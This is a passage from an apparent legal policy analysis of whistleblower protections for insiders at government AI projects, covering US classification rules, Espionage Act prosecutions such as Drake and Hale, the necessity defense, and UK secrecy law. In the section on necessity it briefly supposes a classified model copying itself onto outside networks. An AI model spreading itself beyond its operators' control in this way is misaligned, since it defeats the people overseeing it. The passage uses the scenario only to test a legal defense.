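*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a government-run AGI project replace that test with a reasonable belief that the disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. It also proposes an internal dissent channel. The new test would protect the tester, but also anyone who thinks the project is moving too fast, and officials would object that this turns ordinary policy disputes into protected disclosures. Limiting the broader test to reports to cleared recipients would answer much of that objection, since the secret would stay within the government.

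### Whether the channels are enough

The best evidence that the existing channels can work is that both complaints reached lawmakers without either complainant publishing anything secret. The Ukraine complaint reached them in about six weeks and led to a president's impeachment. Fox called the intelligence behind the Gabbard complaint the most sensitive his office had received in an urgent-concern case. That complaint included details of an NSA intercept of a call between two foreigners, according to CBS News' *DNI whistleblower complaint includes details about intercept of call between foreign nationals*. If the employee had gone to a newspaper instead, the NSA might have lost that source of intelligence over an allegation that two inspectors general did not find credible. An AI insider could do similar damage by publishing a working cyberattack to prove that an agency was careless with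 it.

However, both complaints stalled with an official who had an interest in the outcome or could be fired by the president at will. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* argues that legislatures often lack the access and capacity to oversee secret uses of AI, and that companies cannot fill the gap, partly because government contracts often forbid them to keep usage data. Forethought wants to make it easier for national security whistleblowers to talk to Congress. Its argument is strongest for abuses that continue while a complaint waits. If an agency were using a model to track political opponents, an eight-month delay could last an entire election campaign.

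I think the channels work well enough for a cleared intelligence employee who reports misconduct by someone below the top of her agency. They work badly when the complaint is about the agency's leadership or the president, and those are the cases in which a secret AI project would be most dangerous. Section 306 of the Senate's 2027 intelligence bill would fix one defect by requiring inspectors general to give complainants security instructions within seven days, so a director could no longer block a complaint by staying silent. It would not help an engineer on an Army contract, who cannot use the urgent-concern procedure.

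## Does the ban on classifying information to hide illegality help a discloser?

Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking. This rule seldom helps someone who has already disclosed a secret, because courts rarely let a defendant rely on it and because an illegal program may have been classified for another reason. The rule is more useful to an insider who raises it within the government first.

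### What section 1.7 forbids

Section 1.7 of the Obama administration's order on classification forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to "prevent embarrassment to a person, organization, or agency". The order leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act and the rules made under it. President Ronald Reagan's 1982 order contained nearly the same ban.

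Whether an official has broken section 1.7 depends on why he classified the information. Suppose an agency illegally uses a model to read Americans' messages, which it collects through secret access to a foreign telephone company's cables. An official who classifies the program to protect that access has a legitimate reason, even though the secrecy also hides a crime. But if he classifies a lawyer's memo that calls the program illegal and reveals nothing about how it works, his only apparent purpose is concealment. Many real decisions would have both purposes, and the order has no rule for those.

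Courts have accepted that the government can keep discredited or unlawful conduct secret. In 2011 the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold transcripts in which prisoners at Guantánamo Bay described their treatment in CIA custody. President Obama had already banned the interrogation methods involved, but the court held that his ban did not end the government's authority to classify information about them.

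That case arose under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets a judge decide whether officials properly classified a requested document. Requesters seldom win, but they can at least argue in court that officials broke section 1.7, which someone on trial for leaking the same document often cannot do.

### Why a defendant can seldom use the ban

The order creates no enforceable rights, so a judge has no obvious basis for dismissing a charge because an official broke section 1.7. The Espionage Act's main leak provisions also do not depend on classification, so proving that officials wrongly classified a report would not disprove any element of the offense.

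Classification is an element of some other crimes, but courts have refused to let defendants challenge the decision to classify in prosecutions for two of them. One is section 783 of Title 50, which covers disclosures to foreign agents. Irvin Scarbeck, an officer at the US embassy in Warsaw, gave Polish security police the contents of three classified dispatches after they blackmailed him over an affair. He argued unsuccessfully that prosecutors had to prove the ambassador had classified the dispatches properly.

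In *Irvin C. Scarbeck v. United States of America* (1962), the D.C. Circuit held that prosecutors had to prove only that an authorized official had classified the information and that Scarbeck knew or had reason to know this. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the case would become "a trial of the superior", and the government might have to drop it or reveal further secrets. An employee who thought a marking was wrong could take his reasons to his superiors. The court distinguished the Espionage Act, under which juries decide whether information relates to national defense.

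The other provision is section 798 of Title 18, which covers codes and communications intelligence. Christopher Boyce worked for TRW, a California contractor, and operated an encrypted link to the CIA. He and a friend, Andrew Lee, sold thousands of documents to the Soviet Union for $70,000, of which Boyce received $15,000. A press report in the CIA's files, *BOYCE/LEE CASE*, describes Boyce's testimony that he had agreed to write an account of what he thought was a violation of the law, and that Lee could have had the account released discreetly. Prosecutors repeatedly objected when Boyce began to explain the CIA deception he alleged.

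In *U.S. v. Boyce* (1979), the defendant argued on appeal that the government had improperly classified the information. The Ninth Circuit upheld his conviction and held that under section 798 it does not matter whether the classification was proper. The decision binds federal trial judges in San Francisco, where prosecutors might well bring a case against a frontier lab's employee.

Both defendants gave secrets to hostile intelligence services, so neither case was a good test of how courts would treat a whistleblower. A whistleblower charged under section 798 could argue that its phrase "for reasons of national security" excludes a secret kept only to hide a crime. But *Boyce* leaves little room for that argument, and she would need evidence of the classifying official's motive, which might itself be secret.

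A defendant charged under section 793 of the Espionage Act can still dispute whether the disclosure was potentially damaging, but judges tend to defer to officials on that question too. In *Alfred Knopf Inc v. Colby* (1975), a case about a book on the CIA by two former officials, the Fourth Circuit allowed a judge to consider whether the disputed passages met the standards for classification. But it told judges to presume that officials had done their duty when they marked a document secret.

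The value of evidence about over-classification may depend on where the trial takes place. The jury in *Morison* had to find potential damage, but in 2013 a federal judge in Washington ruled that prosecutors did not have to prove it in the case of Stephen Kim, a State Department analyst who had told a reporter about intelligence on North Korea.

### The Thomas Drake case

Thomas Drake, a senior NSA official, complained to his superiors and to government investigators about waste and unlawful surveillance before he contacted a newspaper reporter. In April 2010 prosecutors charged him with ten felonies. Five were for keeping national defense documents, the others were for obstruction and lying to investigators, and none was for giving secrets to the reporter.

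The first count concerned an email titled "What a Success", which congratulated NSA staff on a project and was marked Secret. In a letter quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, the agency's expert said that the email revealed technical details of the NSA's capabilities and "a specific level of effort and commitment". J. William Leonard, a former director of the Information Security Oversight Office and an unpaid expert for the defense, found no technical details in it, only several unclassified nicknames for programs. The NSA declassified the email while the prosecution was pending. Another document in the case was marked Unclassified, but prosecutors argued that Drake should have known its contents were secret.

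Such weak documents helped Drake because jurors who read a harmless email might doubt that its release could damage the United States. They might also doubt that Drake knew he was breaking the law by keeping it, since the NSA itself had changed its mind about whether the email was secret.

The case collapsed in June 2011, just before trial. The judge had rejected some of the edited passages that prosecutors wanted to show the jury in place of classified text, and prosecutors withdrew several documents rather than reveal more. Drake pleaded guilty to a misdemeanor charge of exceeding his authorized use of a computer and received a year's probation and 240 hours of community service. At the sentencing, Judge Richard Bennett compared the government's conduct to British tyranny before the American Revolution, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Handling of Drake Leak Case was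 “Unconscionable,” Court Said* (2011).

No court ruled that officials had wrongly classified the email. Over-classification helped Drake because it weakened evidence the prosecutors had chosen. By the time they gave up, he had lost his career and spent more than three years under investigation. The same expert would have been much less help to an engineer who had kept a working cyberattack.

Leonard also helped defend the two lobbyists in the *Rosen* case. The judge ruled in early 2009 that Leonard could testify, and the government dropped the charges a few months later. The government also faced the judge's demanding bad-faith requirement, so Leonard's role explains only part of its decision to drop them.

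### Leonard's complaint

After the Drake case ended, Leonard tried to use the order against the officials who had kept the email classified. In July 2011 he filed a complaint with his old office, arguing that NSA and Justice Department officials had willfully broken the classification rules and should be sanctioned. He wrote that he had never seen a more willful violation in 34 years of federal service.

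His successor, John Fitzpatrick, rejected the complaint in December 2012. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Complaint Arising from Thomas Drake Case Dismissed* (2013) quotes his finding of "no violation in either case", referring to the original marking and the decision to keep it. He also said that his office had no authority over decisions to investigate or prosecute, and that it was too narrow to treat one email as the main basis for the case against Drake.

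Leonard (2012) replied that the original marking was a careless reflex and that he had never sought to punish anyone for it. He objected that officials had built a felony charge on the marking and defended it even after the NSA had declassified the email. He also complained that a simple request had taken almost a year and a half to answer.

Fitzpatrick had a fair point about the limits of his authority, but he applied a high standard when he wrote that the officials' actions did not "rise to the level of willful acts". The order also provides for sanctions against officials who classify information improperly through negligence. Fitzpatrick was answering Leonard's complaint, which alleged willfulness. Still, even Leonard, the former head of the office, could not get anyone punished for a marking that the NSA itself had abandoned.

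### Remedies on paper and in practice

The order gives insiders and the public several ways to contest secrecy without disclosing anything.

| Remedy | Who can start it | Who decides | Recorded use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification challenge | An authorized holder of the information | The agency, then an interagency appeals panel | Fewer than 1,000 formal challenges a year in the mid-2010s |
| Sanctions for wrongful classification | Anyone, by complaining to the Information Security Oversight Office | The agency that employs the official | None by the end of 2012, according to Leonard |
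| Mandatory declassification review | Any member of the public | The agency, then the appeals panel | The panel released more text in about 70 percent of the documents it decided in its first two decades |
| Public-interest declassification | No one has a right to it | The agency head or a senior official | No published count |

Under the order, agencies must encourage staff to challenge classifications they believe are improper, protect them from retribution and offer an impartial review. An agency should normally respond within 60 days, and a challenger who has no answer after 120 days can go to the appeals panel. If she wins, the information is no longer classified and she may be free to discuss it, subject to her employer's confidentiality rules.

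Very few people use this procedure to challenge classification. Even 1,000 challenges would be about one for every 49,000 of the 49 million classification decisions made in 2017. Only authorized holders of the information may file a challenge, so an uncleared engineer who learns a secret from a colleague cannot. The appeals panel has representatives from the Defense, State and Justice departments, the National Archives, the director of national intelligence's office and the national security adviser. An agency head who loses can appeal to the president, and the information remains secret in the meantime.

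Instead of proving that officials meant to hide a crime, a challenger can argue that disclosure would cause no identifiable damage. A panel of officials can accept that argument more easily because it does not require them to accuse a colleague of a cover-up.

Sanctions can include reprimand, suspension without pay, dismissal and loss of classification authority. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Former Secrecy Czar Asks Court to Release NSA Document*, Leonard contrasted the routine punishment of people who leak secrets with the treatment of officials who wrongly classify information. He knew of no case in which the government had punished an official for wrongful classification. Fitzpatrick blamed a culture that prioritizes protecting information. Harper's 2026 proposals for the Knight First Amendment Institute call for financial penalties for leaders of agencies that habitually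 over-classify, and cash awards for staff whose good-faith challenges succeed.

Officials can also declassify properly classified information if the public interest in disclosure outweighs the damage. In July 2013, after Edward Snowden's leaks, the director of national intelligence cited the public interest in releasing documents about the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. But the order leaves this choice to officials' discretion, and an insider can't compel it, even if they are right about the law. Officials can also use that discretion to disclose too much. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump says Pulte can declassify ‘whatever’ he wants*, reported former officials' fears that Bill Pulte, a Trump appointee, could expose intelligence secrets.

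### An AI program that is itself unlawful

Suppose the NSA uses a lab's model to search Americans' messages without the warrants that the law requires, and classifies everything about the program. A cleared engineer at the lab wants to reveal the program. The search methods are probably legitimate secrets, because foreign targets could use them to avoid detection. The government has a weaker case for classifying the fact that the agency searches Americans' messages, and the engineer could argue that officials classified it to hide a crime. They would reply that disclosing it would show foreign spies in the United States how the agency looks for them.

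An insider who tells a newspaper about an illegal surveillance program may not get to argue in court that it was classified to hide illegality. The program is probably communications intelligence, so prosecutors could charge her under section 798, and *Boyce* would keep her from disputing the classification. The ban on hiding illegality therefore helps a defendant least when she discloses illegal surveillance, one of the most serious abuses an AI insider could discover.

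A discloser would have a better defense if the secret were a record of misconduct with little technical content. Suppose an Army office skips required tests before it deploys a targeting model, then classifies a memo documenting this. Section 798 would not apply. Under section 793, an expert could testify that the memo contains nothing useful to an enemy and that officials probably marked it Secret to avoid embarrassment. A jury might agree, although prosecutors could argue that an enemy would learn from the memo that the model is unreliable.

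In both cases, the engineer can cite section 1.7 in a report to a cleared inspector general and allege two violations, the unlawful program and the use of classification to hide it. The second allegation gives investigators a reason to examine who classified the program, when, and what justification they recorded. It could succeed even if most details of the program deserve protection.

### Who should judge whether a secret is lawful?

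The best argument against a defense based on section 1.7 is that the government could not keep secrets if everyone who held one could decide whether it was lawful. About four million people were eligible for access to classified information in the late 2010s, and one person's mistaken judgment could expose a lawful program. Even judges disagree about what is legal. In December 2013, two federal judges ruled eleven days apart on the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. One found that it probably violated the Constitution, and the other found it lawful. In 2015, an appeals court held that Congress had never authorized it. An engineer deciding in 2012 whether the program was legal could not have known which view would prevail.

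This is a strong reason not to acquit people merely because they believed a program was illegal. It is a weaker reason to reject a rule under which a court would decide the question after the disclosure and acquit only if officials had in fact used classification to conceal a crime. A discloser who was wrong would still go to prison, so she would have good reason to be careful. The *Scarbeck* court's other worry remains, because the government might have to choose between revealing more secrets to defend the classification and abandoning the prosecution.

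Leonard proposed a more modest change that avoids much of this difficulty. When a criminal case depends on whether information is classified, he would require the government to consult an independent body such as the interagency appeals panel. Holders of secrets would still have to obey the markings, and no jury would have to judge an official's motives. This review might well have removed the "What a Success" email from the Drake indictment. It would do less for an engineer who exposed an unlawful AI program, because the panel's members represent the departments most likely to run one. The panel could also find that the program was illegal but properly classified.

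## Can a defendant argue that the public needed to know?

Under US law, a person who gives defense secrets to the press cannot win an acquittal by proving that the public needed to know them. Congress has never written such a defense into the Espionage Act, and judges have refused to add one. Judges also usually keep the jury from hearing why the defendant disclosed the secrets, so jurors may convict someone who exposed a crime without learning that she meant to.

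### Why motive stays out of the trial

A jury decides whether prosecutors have proved each element of the offense, and the judge admits only evidence that bears on an element. In a case about leaked documents, prosecutors must prove that the defendant acted willfully. An engineer who sends a newspaper a classified report to stop an illegal program knows she is breaking the law, just as an engineer who sells the report does, so the judge treats her reason as irrelevant to what the jury has to decide.

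The extra "reason to believe" requirement for spoken secrets seldom makes the defendant's motive relevant either. In *United States v. Kiriakou*, the judge held that section 793(d) did not allow the former CIA officer to raise a good-faith defense.

Judges applied the rule as early as the 1973 trial of Daniel Ellsberg, who had leaked the Pentagon Papers. Secrecy News' *A Leaker's Motives Are Irrelevant, Govt Says* (2019) recounts that when Ellsberg's lawyer asked him why he had done it, a prosecutor objected and Judge William Byrne agreed that the question was immaterial. When the lawyer said he had never heard of a defendant being stopped from explaining himself to a jury, Byrne replied, "Well, you're hearing one now." Byrne later dismissed the case because of government misconduct, so no jury reached a verdict.

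| What a defendant may want to tell the jury | Usual treatment in a section 793 case |
|---|---|
| She wanted to expose wrongdoing | Excluded, because motive is not an element |
| The disclosure led to reforms | Excluded for the same reason |
| She faces years in prison | Excluded, because the judge decides the sentence |
| Officials often leak and go unpunished | Excluded; only the judge can consider whether a prosecution is unfair |
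| The same facts were already public | Allowed, because the government must have held them closely |
| The disclosure could not have done harm | Allowed under *Morison*, but some judges do not require proof of potential harm |

Jurors can still acquit a defendant because they think she did the right thing, and the government cannot appeal an acquittal. But the judge will not tell them they have this power, and they are unlikely to use it if they have not heard why she disclosed the information.

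### The Daniel Hale case

Daniel Hale helped locate targets for US drone strikes as an Air Force intelligence analyst. He later worked for a contractor at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyzes satellite imagery. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Intelligence Analyst Sentenced to 45 Months in Prison*, he printed 36 documents there, 23 of them unrelated to his work, and gave at least 17 to a reporter or the reporter's outlet. Eleven of the published documents were marked Secret or Top Secret. They described how the government chose people to kill and how often its strikes killed people other than the targets.

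Prosecutors charged Hale with five counts in 2019. That September they asked the court to bar any evidence of good motives, arguing that it would turn the trial into "an inquest of U.S. military and intelligence procedures". Hale's public defenders, Kamens, Richman and Mertz (2019), conceded in *Defendant's Consolidated Response* that the charges did not require an intent to harm the country. But they argued that motive could still matter because Hale might say he had picked only documents that would inform the public without damaging national security, and jurors would need to know his aim to understand how he chose them.

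This was a good argument, because a jury may consider potential damage. The court nevertheless excluded evidence of motive, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Former intelligence contractor, charged under Espionage Act, changes plea to guilty* (2021). On March 31, 2021, about a week before his trial, Hale pleaded guilty to one count of keeping and passing on defense information. The Dissenter's *Drone Whistleblower Charged With Violating Espionage Act Pleads Guilty* reported that prosecutors refused to drop the other four counts until after his sentencing, which left them free to seek a trial if they thought the sentence too light.

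Hale could finally explain himself at sentencing, and he sent the judge an 11-page handwritten letter about the strikes he had taken part in. Prosecutors argued that nobody would reduce a heroin dealer's sentence because he believed heroin helped society. They asked for nine years, and the defense asked for 12 to 18 months, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Daniel Hale sentenced to 45 months in leak prosecution*. Judge Liam O'Grady sentenced him to 45 months and dismissed the remaining counts.

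Neither side proved what harm the leak did. The Dissenter's *Judge Reduces Burden On Prosecutors In Espionage Act Case Against Drone Whistleblower* reports that O'Grady refused to order the government to produce any damage assessments, and that prosecutors said they would not argue that actual harm resulted. Prosecutors later argued that the Islamic State had circulated the documents. Harry Cooper, a former CIA official who reviewed them for the defense, replied that an enemy who had gained an advantage from secret information would never advertise it.

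The Intercept (2021) reported that O'Grady told Hale he "could have been a whistleblower … without taking any of these documents". That advice would be hard for an AI insider to follow. If an engineer claimed, without documents, that a secret targeting model often mistook civilians for soldiers, officials could deny it and outsiders could not check whether it was true. She might also commit a crime by speaking.

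### How secret evidence gets into a trial

Some defendants need classified evidence to show that a document was harmless or already public. The Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 sets out how a federal criminal court handles such evidence. Congress passed it mainly to stop "graymail", in which a defendant threatens to reveal secrets at trial so that the government will drop the charges. The main steps are in the Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024):

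1. After the indictment, the judge sets a timetable and issues an order protecting any secrets that the government gives the defense. Defense lawyers generally need clearances, and a Justice Department security officer helps them apply. Judges and jurors do not need clearances.
2. The government can ask to delete classified passages from the evidence it must hand over, or to replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts. It may explain its reasons to the judge alone.
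3. The defendant tells the court and the government in writing exactly which classified information she expects to reveal. If she is vague or leaves something out, the judge can exclude it.
4. The judge decides before trial whether each item is relevant and admissible. The hearing is closed if the attorney general certifies that a public one might reveal secrets.
5. The government can offer a substitute for any item the judge admits, such as a summary. The judge must accept it if it gives the defendant "substantially the same ability to make his defense".
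6. If the judge rejects the substitute, the attorney general can still forbid disclosure. The judge must then dismiss the indictment, unless a lesser remedy, such as dropping one count, would better serve justice.

The government can immediately appeal a ruling that would reveal classified information, and the trial waits until the appeal is decided. A defendant normally cannot appeal until after a conviction.

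The act does not change the rules on what evidence is relevant, but it lets the government ask the judge to apply them before trial. Suppose an engineer is charged with leaking a classified report on how an Army model fails. She asks to use secret test logs to show that researchers had already published the same weakness. The judge should find the logs relevant, and the government must then offer a fair summary, reveal them or risk having the charge dismissed. Suppose she also asks to use logs showing that the Army aimed the model at protesters, which is why she leaked the report. The judge will probably rule that these logs concern only her motive, and the jury would not see them.

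Defendants have complained that the notice requirement forces them to reveal their strategy. Courts have rejected this argument (Graver 2017, *The Classified Information Procedures Act*). One judge compared the requirement to the rule that defendants must announce an alibi in advance.

Secrecy measures at trial can also influence jurors. The Congressional Research Service's *Protecting Classified Information and the Rights of Criminal Defendants* (2016) describes the trial of Jeffrey Sterling, a former CIA officer convicted of giving secrets to a reporter. Some witnesses were to testify from behind screens, and the Fourth Circuit ruled that jurors could not learn their names. Sterling objected that jurors would take the screens as proof that the information was sensitive, which he disputed. The court thought a jury instruction would solve this, but an instruction may not be enough when the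 whole defense is that the leak was harmless.

The act also helps defendants. The government cannot show the jury classified evidence that it hides from the defendant. Although an engineer may struggle to find a cleared lawyer before she discloses anything, the court will help her get one after prosecutors charge her. The Drake prosecution collapsed partly because the government had to choose between revealing a secret and weakening its case.

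### The First Amendment argument

Leakers have argued that the Constitution protects them even if the Espionage Act does not. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Morison* in 1988, but its three judges gave different reasons. Judge Donald Russell treated the case largely as theft and thought that passing stolen documents to a magazine did not turn the theft into protected speech. Judge Harvie Wilkinson took the speech interest more seriously, writing that "national security is public security, not government security from informed criticism." He still voted to uphold the conviction because he thought judges lacked the information to weigh a leak's value against its danger. Judge Phillips relied on the requirement that the government prove potential harm.

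In their *Reply in Support of Motion to Dismiss the Indictment* (2019), Hale's lawyers argued that *Morison* no longer settled the question because prosecutions of journalists' sources had since become regular and discouraged protected speech. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers*, only one person in the twentieth century was convicted under the Espionage Act of sharing information with the press. The Reporters Committee counted 18 cases involving journalists' sources after 2009.

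They also disputed the government's main answer, that the Act punishes only people who know they are breaking the law. They wrote that a ban on flag burning would be just as unconstitutional if it punished only people who meant to burn a flag. They imagined officials classifying evidence of a military bribery scandal. A reporter who published it would know that the government considered it secret, and prosecutors could claim that jailing the guilty officers would slightly reduce military readiness.

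O'Grady refused to dismiss the charges in November 2019 because appeals courts had rejected similar arguments, CBS News reported. Two months later, a federal judge in New York rejected Joshua Schulte's claim that the Act was overbroad, according to The Washington Times (2020). Schulte was a former CIA engineer accused of leaking hacking tools. The Supreme Court has never ruled on a media source's First Amendment defense.

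Cleared staff have a weaker claim than uncleared colleagues or safety nonprofits, because they promised secrecy in exchange for access. But the two lobbyists in *United States v. Rosen* (2006) had made no such promise either, and a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia still refused to strike down the Espionage Act for them. He protected them by reading it narrowly. Papandrea (2011), a law professor, would extend that protection to everyone outside the government by requiring proof that they intended to harm the United States or were recklessly indifferent to harming it.

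### Why necessity fails

A hiker who breaks into a cabin to survive a blizzard can plead necessity, arguing that she broke the law to prevent something worse. She must show that the danger was imminent, that she reasonably expected breaking in to avert it, and that she had no legal alternative. In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a judge need not let the jury consider the defense if the defendant has no evidence for one of its requirements.

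Leakers usually fail the last requirement because they could have gone to an inspector general or the intelligence committees. Arguing that these channels are slow does not help much. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a case about protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson over US policy in El Salvador, the Ninth Circuit ruled that necessity never excuses breaking one law to protest a different government policy, because Congress can always change the policy. A lab engineer tried in San Francisco for leaking proof of illegal surveillance would face that precedent.

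A necessity defense would fit an emergency better. Suppose a classified model starts copying itself onto outside networks, and an engineer tells one network's operator a secret detail that lets him block it. The danger is immediate, the warning directly reduces it, and an inspector general would need days to act. No court has considered such a case. The engineer would still have to explain why she could not first reach a cleared official who could shut the model down. Warning the operator would be much easier to defend than posting the detail online.

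### The case for a new defense

*A Public Accountability Defense for National Security Leakers and Whistleblowers* (Benkler, 2014) proposes that Congress create such a defense. Benkler starts from the premise that secret agencies, like other organizations, make serious mistakes that their own staff come to see as normal. Congress and the courts cannot reliably correct these mistakes, because they depend on the agencies for information. An insider who breaks the rules may then be the only person who can expose a mistake. Benkler's main example is Edward Snowden's leak. Within six months of it, members of Congress had introduced 19 bills to reform the NSA's bulk collection and its oversight.

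His last premise is that officials cannot be trusted to spare people who embarrass them. Strossen (2015), a law professor, also argues that the government prosecutes those who reveal its abuses and ignores leaks that make it look good. Hale's lawyers pointed out that someone had reportedly given the makers of the film *Zero Dark Thirty* classified details of the hunt for Osama bin Laden.

Benkler's defense would cover a person who reasonably believed she was exposing substantial lawbreaking, or a substantial systemic error or abuse that broke no law. She would also have to take care to avoid serious harm that outweighed the benefit, and use a channel likely to inform the public. An AI insider who revealed unlawful surveillance without describing how the model worked could meet these conditions. One who published the model's weights as proof would probably fail the condition on avoiding harm.

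According to *The Public Interest Defense*, Heidi Kitrosser, another law professor, proposes that judges weigh the public interest in a disclosure against its harm. Her test addresses the weakness Wilkinson identified in 1988 only if judges question officials' predictions of harm, which they have seldom done.

Rahul Sagar, a political theorist, is more doubtful in his book *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). He agrees with Benkler that Congress and the courts struggle to oversee secret programs and that leaks can expose abuses. But he denies that leakers are good judges of the public interest. An insider sees only part of a program, may have a grudge or a party loyalty, and doesn't answer to voters. If she stays anonymous, the public cannot assess her motives. Sagar therefore thinks a whistleblower should have clear evidence of wrongdoing, reveal no more than necessary and normally give her name.

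These demands are close to Benkler's conditions, and the two mainly disagree about whether mistaken leaks are an acceptable risk. Under Benkler's defense, a jury would judge the insider's decision after the leak, but convicting her would not undo the damage if she had been wrong. Sagar's point about partial knowledge applies strongly to large AI projects. A tester may see a model fail dangerously without knowing that another team has already fixed the fault or that the agency has decided not to use the model. Her case is stronger when the document itself shows the abuse, such as an order to monitor a list of journalists.

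### Why officials tolerate many leaks

*The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) argues that weak enforcement against leakers benefits senior officials. Pozen counted fewer than a dozen criminal cases against suspected leakers in US history, even though officials leak constantly. Senior officials often "plant" secrets with reporters to promote their policies. If the government punished every real leak, readers would realize that any unpunished leak was a plant and trust it less. By tolerating some leaks it dislikes, the White House keeps its own leaks believable.

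Sagar (2013) replied that legal and technological obstacles and political pressure also keep officials from stopping leaks. If Pozen is right, an engineer at a lab should not expect much tolerance, since she is not one of the officials who benefit from the practice. If Sagar is right, her safety depends on how hard she is to find, and a lab that logs every person who opens a file could identify her quickly. The rise in prosecutions after 2009 suggests that neither reason for leniency gives junior staff much protection.

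### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed several reforms since 2020, but none became law. Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Ro Khanna introduced the Espionage Act Reform Act in 2020, and sponsors reintroduced it in 2022. It would have protected journalists and others who publish secrets, but not the people with security clearances who supply them. In 2020, then-Representative Tulsi Gabbard proposed letting defendants argue that they had meant to expose wrongdoing. Representative Rashida Tlaib offered a similar change as an amendment to the annual defense bill in 2022.

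Supporters of a public-interest defense have not found a large enough coalition to enact one. The defense would take power from whichever party controls the executive branch, and the Justice Department has brought leak cases under presidents of both parties.

### The United Kingdom

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British secrecy law would matter to many of its staff. The Official Secrets Act 1989 applies to government contractors and their employees as well as to officials. A company becomes a contractor by supplying goods or services to a minister or the armed forces, among others, so an engineer could come under the Act through her employer's contract. Contractors commit a crime if they make a "damaging" disclosure about subjects such as defense or intelligence. Members of the intelligence services commit a crime if they disclose anything about their work without authority,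 even if the disclosure does no damage. Ministers can apply this stricter rule to other people by notifying them in writing, and could do so to an engineer who builds models for the intelligence services. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten under section 793.

British juries once gave leakers some protection. In 1985 Clive Ponting, a defense official, stood trial for sending a member of Parliament documents about the sinking of an Argentine warship. The judge told jurors that Ponting's belief that he had acted in the public interest was no defense, but they acquitted him, according to *Security Services, Leaks and the Public Interest* (2003). Parliament then considered a public-interest defense for the 1989 Act and rejected it.

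David Shayler tested the new Act. He had worked for MI5, the domestic security service, and in 1997 he gave a newspaper documents and information about its work. He spent three years in Paris, then returned, he said, "to allow a jury of 12 of my fellow citizens to judge me" (quoted in the Court of Appeal judgment published by BAILII). Before the trial, a judge ruled that he could not argue that the public interest justified his disclosures.

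In *R v David Michael Shayler* (2002), the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, upheld that ruling. It found the Act compatible with the right to free expression because the ban was not absolute. Shayler could have reported crimes to the police or senior officials, asked for permission to say more, and gone to court if his superiors refused. A jury convicted him in November 2002, and he received six months in prison.

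The court assumed that officials would consider a request to disclose fairly and that a judge could correct them if they did not. Asking permission is more realistic for a memoirist than for an engineer who wants to warn the public about a model already in use. Prosecutors may also hesitate to test the law. In 2004 they dropped a case against Katharine Gun after her lawyers asked for the government's legal advice on the Iraq war. Gun, a translator, had leaked a memo about spying on United Nations delegates before the war.

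The Law Commission, an independent body that advises on legal reform in England and Wales, opposed a public-interest defense in its 2017 consultation. Its final report (Law Commission, 2020) recommended one for anyone charged under the 1989 Act, including journalists. The defendant would have to show that both the subject and the manner of the disclosure were in the public interest. According to the law firm Bindmans, public servants would be expected to go first to a new independent commissioner with power to investigate, and could use the defense only in rare cases where that was not enough. The commissioner would address Sagar's worry about partial knowledge, because someone who could see the whole program would examine the complaint before the public heard it.

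In return for the defense, the commission recommended that prosecutors no longer have to prove that a public servant's leak did damage, as Scottish Legal News' *Recommended spy laws include full defence to unauthorised disclosure* noted. It also asked Parliament to consider longer sentences for the worst offenses. The National Security Act 2023 replaced the older spying laws but did not add the defense. Canada and Germany already have limited statutory defenses. Canada's covers some people bound to secrecy who disclose serious crimes, and Germany excludes certain unconstitutional acts from its definition of a state secret.

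## What do the contractor-operated nuclear laboratories show?

Contractors have designed US nuclear weapons at government-owned laboratories since the University of California began running Los Alamos in 1943. These laboratories are the closest existing model for a government-owned AI project with private staff. Their employees have better formal legal protection than most people who do classified work for contractors, but several who raised problems lost their jobs and recovered money only later, if at all.

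### The government's secrets and the contractor's staff

The government owns Los Alamos and its weapons designs, but the scientists work for Triad National Security, a partnership of the University of California, Texas A&M University and the research nonprofit Battelle. Under a management and operating contract, the Energy Department pays Triad the cost of the work plus a fee that depends partly on the department's yearly assessment of the contractor. When the department replaces a contractor, most of the staff stay and work for the new one.

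The Department of Energy grants its own clearances. A Q clearance allows access up to Top Secret, including Restricted Data. An L clearance allows access up to Secret, but only up to Confidential for Restricted Data. If the department questions an employee's eligibility, she can ask for a hearing before its Office of Hearings and Appeals. The same office decides many retaliation complaints, so it may judge both whether a contractor retaliated against a scientist and whether she keeps her clearance.

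The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports in *Department of Energy* (2016) that the department is also the main safety regulator at its own sites, which is unusual among operators of nuclear facilities. An independent board has advised the department on safety at its defense nuclear facilities since 1988, but it cannot order changes.

### Who pays for a retaliation claim

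When a worker accuses a contractor of retaliation, the Energy Department usually pays the contractor's legal costs while the case continues. The department generally cannot reimburse those costs if the contractor loses on the merits, but a contractor that settles can often recover both its legal costs and the settlement. Many settlements forbid the worker to discuss the facts.

Workers pay their own lawyers, sometimes with a share of any award. In a random sample of 30 complete case files, GAO found that 22 workers appeared to have no lawyer, while lawyers had submitted 26 of the contractors' responses. After GAO's report, the department told its contract staff that a contractor is not necessarily entitled to its defense costs even if it wins, according to FEDweek.

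The general whistleblower law for civilian contractors is stricter about settlements and lets a contractor recover the cost only if the worker had very little chance of winning. Contractors therefore have a reason to settle weak claims at public expense and to think harder before retaliating against someone with a strong claim.

### The laboratories' own retaliation rules

The Department of Energy created a whistleblower program for contractor employees in 1992, because the Whistleblower Protection Act covers only federal staff and most people at the department's sites work for contractors. Lawyers call it Part 708, after its place in federal regulations. It protects workers who report a substantial violation of law, a substantial and specific danger, fraud, gross mismanagement, gross waste or abuse of authority. They can report to their employer, an Energy Department official, a member of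 Congress or another official who oversees the site.

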